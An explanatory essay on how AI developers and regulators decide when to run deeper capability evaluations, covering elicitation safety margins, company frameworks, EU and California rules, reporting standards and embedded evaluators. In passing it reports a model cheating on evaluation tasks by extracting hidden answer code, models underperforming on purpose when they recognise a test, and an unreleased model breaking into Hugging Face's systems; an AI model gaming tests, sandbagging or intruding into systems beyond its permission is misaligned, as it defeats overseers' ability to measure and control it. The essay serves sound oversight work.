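Evaluators often don't have time for full elicitation before a release. METR's 2024 guidelines therefore proposed doing a moderate amount of elicitation and adding a safety margin for whatever it missed. Under the accompanying protocol (METR, 2024), an evaluator would adjust the measured score upwards for later improvements before comparing it with a capability threshold. METR wanted the whole evaluation to take a small team about a month and cost a few million dollars.

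The evaluators would also sign declarations that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their margin was large enough. Ideally, another team would later try to beat their result. METR left the size of the margin to the evaluators and described its recommendations as informed guesses, because it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way.

To estimate roughly how much further training and better prompts and tools can raise a model's score, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering science questions. The raw model solved 5%. After OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools, it solved 30% in the same basic harness. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the score to 38%,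 though this increase could have been chance.

The results suggest a modest margin for a model its developer has already trained well and a very large one for a raw model. But they are old, so the margin they suggest may now be too small. GPT-4's success rate levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, while all ten models in AISI's more recent hacking tests were still improving at 50 million.

METR now puts more weight on measurement. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, and check whether it had enough tokens and whether it cheated. This usually takes at least one or two weeks, longer than the four business days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra.

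METR's published description of this procedure doesn't include a fixed margin. Instead, METR has relied on models being well short of the danger it is testing for. For example, it estimated a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged the model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on earlier ones.

That argument gets harder to make as models improve. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded and over 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term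 trend in capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

No sensible margin could cover a range that wide. METR's tasks were also too short to give reliable horizons above 16 hours. METR updated its measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended.

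### When a developer should measure the gap

A margin is easiest to defend when a model scores so far below the threshold that adding the largest elicitation gap found on similar tasks would still leave it short. Evaluators should also have read the failures and fixed the spurious ones, and the score should have stopped rising before the budget ran out. The margin is even easier to defend if recent models with similar training had small gaps on the same benchmark. Repeating the full elicitation for every minor update would then take a lot of work and probably change nothing.

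A developer should measure the gap when adding the margin would bring the score near or above the threshold, when the score is still rising at the budget limit, when refusals or software faults explain many failures, or when the model is a new generation. In McFadyen and colleagues' results, a ten-point margin would have been far too large for HealthBench and too small for some models on Humanity's Last Exam, so using one margin for every benchmark is hard to justify.

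A large margin could also encourage developers to measure for themselves, as the mark-up on the EU's import defaults does. A developer that thought its model had a small gap could measure it and replace the margin with the result. But weak elicitation would also produce a small gap, so the measured figure should replace the margin only if someone outside the company can check the measurement.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a stricter rule. Regulators would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, and would halt development if developers couldn't do so. The paper concludes that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so the rule could stop much work on safe models. Applying it only to models near a threshold would be more practical.

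AISI has tried something close to a tiered approach in its own testing. Its 2024 pilot began with automated tests that took a few days. Concerning or surprising results would trigger one or two weeks of bespoke elicitation and some expert testing. A large jump in capability could then lead to several weeks of more extensive work, including studies of how much the model helps people. AISI described the tiers as a work in progress, and they did not set what developers had to report.

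Like the IPCC's test for key categories, the pilot relies on a rough first result, and AISI acknowledged that it was an open question how far to trust the light tests. One way to find out would be to run the heavier tests anyway on a few models that pass the light ones, and count how often the light tests were wrong.

### What elicitation can't rule out

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that a test can prove that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. If a model fails 50 independent attempts at a task, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 6% with those prompts and tools, but it could be much higher with a better set-up. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the most a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

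Methods also improve after release. Someone may build a better harness, and falling prices may let more people afford a budget of 50 million tokens. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* suggests that developers forecast such improvements and periodically repeat their evaluations as conditions change. This works best if the developer can still restrict the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't take them back, so its original margin has to cover any capabilities others may later add through further training.

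A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, for example by performing below its ability or being more cautious than it would be with a real user. The network asks evaluators to report any signs that a model has recognised a test, but warns that a model can recognise one without mentioning it. More prompts and a larger budget won't necessarily solve this problem.

METR's 2024 guidelines suggest partially checking an elicitation procedure by trying it on a "password-locked" model. Researchers train such a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so they know what a successful procedure should find. If the evaluators can't recover the hidden ability, their procedure is too weak. Recovering it shows that the procedure works against one kind of hiding, but another model might hide an ability differently.

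## When company frameworks and laws require deeper testing

Thorough elicitation takes weeks, so developers can't repeat it for every small update. A few have published rules for deciding which models need deeper tests, and lawmakers in the EU and California have built on these rules. These rules are the closest thing the AI field has to triggers for deeper testing, though most leave the decision to the developer.

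### OpenAI's screening tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards even during development.

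OpenAI tests for these levels in two ways. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives" are slower and can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. The process works roughly like this:

1. Staff run the scalable evaluations on every covered model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best tools available.
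2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders.
3. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.
4. The group can instead conclude that the model has reached a dangerous level, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

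The first step already includes elicitation, so this screening should miss fewer dangerous models than a default procedure with a standard prompt. But no score automatically leads to a deep dive, because the group decides after weighing all the evidence.

OpenAI's rule for which models to screen also has a gap. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if their capability has increased unexpectedly, and finding that out requires at least a brief test. These updates matter more than they used to because, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

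### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's model Astra went through both stages in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company acted before it was certain. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving the model. By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements, but a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covered.

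After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to trigger the company's tougher safeguards, and that OpenAI planned to release it to a limited group initially.

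The final classification came 25 days after the first announcement. Treating Astra as Critical in the meantime was a good choice, because a developer that waits for the deeper test before adding protections could spend those weeks running a dangerous model with weak ones. It also works like a conservative default, since the developer bears the burden of the precautions until it has better evidence.

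The rest of the framework was less ready. OpenAI is supposed to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still under way, and a new version doesn't seem to have appeared yet. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny in August because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra is therefore limited evidence of how cautious the company would be under less scrutiny.

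OpenAI has since added a simpler trigger. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. The reviews are required even if the model scores low.

### Anthropic's comparison with earlier models

Under older rules such as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also screened new models, using a quick comparison with previous models to decide whether a new one needed a full assessment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's first version also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

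Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

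Comparing each new model with the last one analysed, rather than with the previous release, stops small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Suppose Anthropic analyses a model that scores 50 on a test, then releases models that score 54, 58, 62 and 66. Each scores only four points higher than the one before, but the last scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic analysed. The regular reports are a second safeguard, because they cover every public model whatever its score.

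However, Anthropic itself decides what counts as "significantly" more capable. These triggers also determine when it must publish an analysis, but not which tests it must run. The company says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

The threshold for outside review is much higher. Anthropic must get one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. "Highly capable" means the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a novice make a known chemical weapon wouldn't meet that definition, so Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on it without an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term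 Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could still ask for one.

### The EU's two levels of evaluation

The EU has the closest thing to a tiered standard for testing AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission expects the chapter to matter only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

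A company that signs the Code agrees to two kinds of evaluation.

| | Lighter evaluation | Full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| When | At points the company chooses and justifies, such as a certain amount of training | Before release, and again if the case for the model's safety weakens |
| Method | Automated tests are enough | Rigorous tests, including open-ended exploration |
| Elicitation | No set standard | State of the art, matching likely attackers and expected uses |
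| Time | No set minimum | At least 20 business days for most risks |
| Outside evaluators | Optional | Required, with two exceptions |

Under the Code, a rigorous result should be accurate in the test setting, be a good guide to what the model does outside it, and be reproducible by others. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it must also add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation.

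Every covered model gets the full assessment before release, even if it scores low on a light test. The light tests mainly help the company catch problems earlier. The company may also have to reassess a model after release, for instance if it gives the model new tools or a much larger computing budget.

### Models "similarly safe or safer"

The first exception to outside evaluation is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the company must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

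1. It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the older one on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

Suppose a company's assessed model scores 70 on a general benchmark, 55 on hacking and 40 on biology. The company then develops a cheaper model that scores 69, 54 and 46. If the other conditions hold, the new model could skip outside evaluation for hacking but not for biology. This is a sensible way to save work, much like the IPCC's rule that lets a country use a higher tier only for the significant parts of its forest carbon.

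The company must still evaluate the new model itself, though it needn't repeat earlier work that remains valid. For a risk where the model qualifies, the company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can skip the six-monthly updates to its report for the EU's AI Office.

In the IPCC's test for key categories, a poor first estimate can hide a large source of emissions. The Code avoids this weakness by requiring the light benchmarks used to compare a new model with an old one to meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the full tests. A company that followed the Code therefore couldn't use a poorly built test harness to make the new model look no better.

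The choice of reference model is a bigger problem. A company may use any model it had on the market before the Code came out, unless it has reason to think the risks are unacceptable. That model may never have had the kind of assessment the Code now requires, so a new model could qualify by being no more capable than one nobody had tested thoroughly.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a model that took the lighter route can become the reference for the next one. If it can, ten models that each scored one point higher than the last might all qualify, even though the tenth was ten points above the only model outsiders had tested. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring a comparison with the last model that went through the full process, as Anthropic does with its public analyses.

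A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it is dangerous. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

### Outside evaluators and small firms

The second exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Evaluators need expertise in the risk and good information security, and they can't be financially dependent on the company.

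Some exception is probably necessary because there are few such evaluators. The EU's carbon levy on imports had a similar shortage of verifiers in its first year, but it requires an importer without a verifier to use a default with a published mark-up. An AI company without an evaluator instead decides for itself how much uncertainty to add. A fixed addition to the safety margin would be harder for the company to minimise.

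Small and medium-sized firms can put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but they are not generally exempt from testing. This seems right, because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

The Code also requires companies to assess "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI's main framework leaves out. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in that framework in 2025, but it includes harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

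### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has stricter requirements for publication than for testing. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), so a model that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations in its original training and 0.2 × 10^26 in later training would be over the threshold.

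How much a developer must publish depends on its revenue.

| | Any developer above the computing threshold | Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| With each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and any role for outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | Not required | Published, followed and reviewed every year |
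| Risks from internal use | Not required | Summaries sent to the state, normally every three months |

A large developer's framework must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its approach to using outside evaluators. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run, how well to elicit the model's capabilities or what score should lead to a deeper test. The developer makes those choices, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

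This gives companies that want to avoid fines a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises deeper testing whenever a model scores above 60% on a hacking benchmark, and another promises it "where appropriate". If both companies' models score 65% and neither company does the testing, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second may not have. The legislature could fix this by setting a minimum level of detail for frameworks.

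An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Governments have too little evidence to write good technical rules, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to design their own practices, makes them disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Singer and colleagues see the law as a first step and want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They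 leave open which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. The answers may matter beyond California, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

### What each trigger would get wrong

These rules use four main kinds of trigger, and each would misclassify some models.

| What the trigger tracks | Where it applies | A case it could miss | A case it could flag needlessly |
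|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | EU AI Act, SB 53 | A small model trained on the answers of a much larger one | An inefficient model that newer ones have overtaken |
| Company size | SB 53 | A start-up with billions from investors but few customers | A large retailer with a mediocre model |
| Screening score | OpenAI, lighter tests in the EU | A model with a dangerous skill that the tests don't cover | A model that has memorised the answers |
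| Similarity to an assessed model | EU Code, Anthropic | A model with the same scores but an unnoticed tendency to evade oversight | A model that has improved only at translation |

Training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and developers become three times as efficient every year. In a little over two years, training the same ability would take only 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Training compute also doesn't reflect abilities gained after training. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, larger token budgets greatly extended the hacking tasks that models could complete, without further training.

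The EU's threshold also risks covering too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed it would apply to 5–15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 training operations within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give companies a quick way to show that a model shouldn't be covered.

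Even so, computing power has two advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and can't reduce the figure by testing the model badly. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider how early developers can tell whether they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

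Revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford the work. The law also uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as a large developer until 2028, and it might release several leading models before then. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a big company can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

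Screening scores and comparisons are closer to what matters, but the developer produces them and could get them wrong. A model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to overcome this or assuming a conservative upper limit for the model's ability.

Computing power is probably best used to decide who must take part. Scores and comparisons can then determine how deeply to test each model, and a regular deadline can catch gradual changes that both miss. Company size is a reasonable basis for giving a firm help or simpler paperwork, but a poor basis for deciding whether its model needs testing.

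### How much to leave to developers

Developers have a reasonable case for discretion. Threats and tests both change quickly, and SWE-bench Verified shows how soon a fixed benchmark can stop being useful. An expert can also notice something that a written rule doesn't cover. In Astra's case, OpenAI relied partly on expert assessments and announced its concern within days of the first results.

Anthropic also argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, adds that the old commitments were never as binding as they looked, because Anthropic could always revise them. That is true, but it is also a good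 reason to put the most important commitments into law.

The competition argument applies much better to pausing than to testing. A company that paused could lose its place among the leaders, but a few weeks of deeper evaluation would usually hurt its position much less. The company could often do some of that evaluation while it finished developing the model.

Critics object that outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a vague promise. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's document for giving little detail about its evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the criticism more broadly, scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

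Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion, so companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices. Governance would reach 75%, compared with a median of 20%, but risk analysis and evaluation would reach only 28%, compared with 17%. That last category includes the thresholds that trigger further action. Companies could copy one another's oversight arrangements fairly easily, but none has a good method for setting triggers that the others could copy.

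These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score badly and still test its models well, or score well and test them badly. The scoring involves judgement, and the criteria come from industries with decades more experience. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the company's score describes a version that is no longer in force. The study is still strong evidence that outsiders couldn't use most of these documents to predict when a company would test further.

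A compromise would let developers test more than a rule requires but make them justify testing less. Large power stations in the EU's carbon market must similarly justify using a lower tier.

For AI, a developer could set its indicative thresholds before training ends and file them with a regulator. A score above a threshold would require a deep dive unless the regulator accepted a written reason to skip it. Experts could still order a deep dive at any score. Under such a rule in August, OpenAI could have responded to Astra just as quickly, but it couldn't have decided alone that a worrying result needed no further testing.

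## Reporting a developer's own tests so that outsiders can check them

Before a regulator could accept a developer's reasons for skipping a deep dive, it would need to know how the developer ran its first tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for describing such tests when they are benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

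STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, so a developer can get full marks for describing a bad test, as long as readers could tell from the description that it was bad. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

### What a report has to include

| Group | Number of criteria | What readers should learn |
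|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on, which scores would rule it in or out, and what a typical question looks like |
| Construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answer key, and how reliable the grading was |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, prompts, tools and budget |
| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
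| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded and why, and whether its staff disagreed |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, the three criteria about human graders don't apply if an AI model grades the answers.

The criterion about ruling a danger in or out is probably the most useful for a tiered standard. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering its questions is much easier than giving real help in a laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer would need to test further. A developer that publishes such a cut-off in advance has in effect stated which scores call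 for further testing.

A developer must at least describe the prompts and tools it used for elicitation and how it sampled the model's answers. Full credit also requires details such as the token limit and, if possible, example prompts. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be the most informative measures of performance, since a single dangerous answer could do a lot of harm.

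The developer then has to explain how much each piece of evidence contributed to its conclusion and what results would have changed that conclusion. For full credit, it must also disclose whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. It should report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, because a few hours would suggest a rushed decision.

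### Grading an invented report

Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list for full credit. A report gets 0.5 points for meeting the whole minimum and 1 point if it also includes all or most of the rest. Suppose a company publishes this:

> We tested Heron on all 150 short-answer questions in a benchmark about fixing failed virology experiments, to see whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. With our best prompts and web search, it answered 52% correctly (95% confidence interval 44–60%). Experts score 60%. We concluded that Heron is below our danger threshold and released it without extra safeguards.

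| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.5 | Names the attacker, the weapon and the skill, but not why the test is a good measure of that skill |
| Ruling in or out | 0 | Doesn't explain what any score would show |
| Number of questions | 1 | Gives the number and makes clear that the company used them all |
| Elicitation | 0 | "Our best prompts" doesn't describe the prompts, and the sampling method is missing |
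| Uncertainty | 0.5 | Gives an interval but not the number of runs |
| Expert sample | 0 | Omits how many experts took the test and their qualifications |
| Conclusion | 0.5 | Links the conclusion to a decision, but mentions no other evidence |
| What would have changed the conclusion | 0 | Missing |

The total is 2.5 out of 8, and the omissions matter. The interval reaches 60%, so Heron might be as good as the experts. If the company had decided before the test that only a score below 45% would rule out the dangerous skill, Heron's 52% should have led to more testing, but readers of this report couldn't tell.

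A total score can hide which details are missing. A report could describe its graders perfectly, leave out elicitation, and still score highly. To avoid this, McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. The paper counts 23 criteria, apparently by treating alternatives such as human and AI grading as one.

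Eight of the criteria were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. But no single report came close to combining these practices. For its best-documented test, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three companies used versions of the same virology test. Only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals, but it left out the experts' scores, which the other two included.

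None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusions. For instance, Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or complicated plans.

Readers can misinterpret a score when details of the test are missing. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. When the test's creator, SecureBio, later required models to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were near the highest score it allowed.

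The study's three researchers had all helped write STREAM, and they found that grading required some judgement, although they invited the companies' safety teams to challenge the results. The models are also old, and it seemed to the researchers that reports were becoming more detailed. I would therefore use the study to see what developers tend to leave out, not to rank the companies today. Details about elicitation are probably missing from reports outside biology too, since Reuel and colleagues found that most published results on benchmarks of all kinds left out basic settings.

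### Details too sensitive to publish

Some omissions are sensible because a full report on a biological test could help someone make a weapon. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for leaving a sensitive detail out of its report if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it.

ISED recommends deciding what to share according to the audience. The table applies its three levels to an invented virology benchmark.

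| Audience | What the evaluator might share |
|---|---|
| The public | The score and its interval, how experts wrote and checked the questions, and a harmless made-up example |
| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | The real questions and the prompts that got around the model's refusals |
| The model's developer | The weaknesses the evaluator found, in enough detail to fix them |

ISED also suggests that impartial third parties hold the questions that evaluators keep secret to prevent contamination.

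The independent party's statement is much more useful if it includes a judgement. "We have seen the prompts" shows only that the prompts exist. METR went further when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It compared the full report with the public version and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public report and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on private evidence, so that readers would know which ones they had to take on trust.

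### Evaluators inside the companies

A report can meet every criterion and still be false. Heron's developer could claim to have tuned its prompts on a separate set of questions, but only someone with access to its logs could confirm this. The EU's carbon market has accredited verifiers to check companies' emissions reports, and AI has no equivalent. NPR reported that in September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

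Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo's come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and from Apollo's announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

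| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, minus anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded areas | Only with staff OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest people |
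| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports with its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR has better terms than Apollo. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This restriction could matter for two of STREAM's criteria, because employees may be the best source on whether staff disagreed about a result or had too little time to consider it.

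OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the research team.

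Neither company has given an outside evaluator this kind of access specifically to check chemical and biological benchmarks. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the top level. SecureBio has the lowest level of access for its review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Yet Anthropic lists freedom to publish among the four things an evaluator needs. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

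At OpenAI, the four organisations are studying alignment, which is whether models do what their developers intend, and the systems for monitoring models. The work closest to a check on the company's own testing is a six-week pilot in which Transluce, a research lab, will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). A similar review of biological tests would be a very useful next step.

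### Minimum terms

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on the findings.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
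3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions follow a time-limited process and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Companies can't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for example through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

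METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition, although the letter makes no exception for model architecture. Apollo's falls well short. OpenAI does better on the second condition, with four organisations working inside the company. Some signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these conditions, but people would expect similar ones of an auditor in most industries.

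*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but a time limit is important because an open-ended delay could keep a bad result secret until after a model's release.

### From access to evidence

Outsiders can be given more evidence than they can properly examine, and better terms of access alone won't solve this problem. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums it up. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

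One solution is to give evaluators a narrower question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. This fits well with STREAM, because a developer that has published what would change its conclusion has already told the evaluator what to look for. An evaluator could check Heron's result by reading the transcripts, rerunning some of the questions and trying better prompts. However, a developer could choose claims that are easy to defend, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

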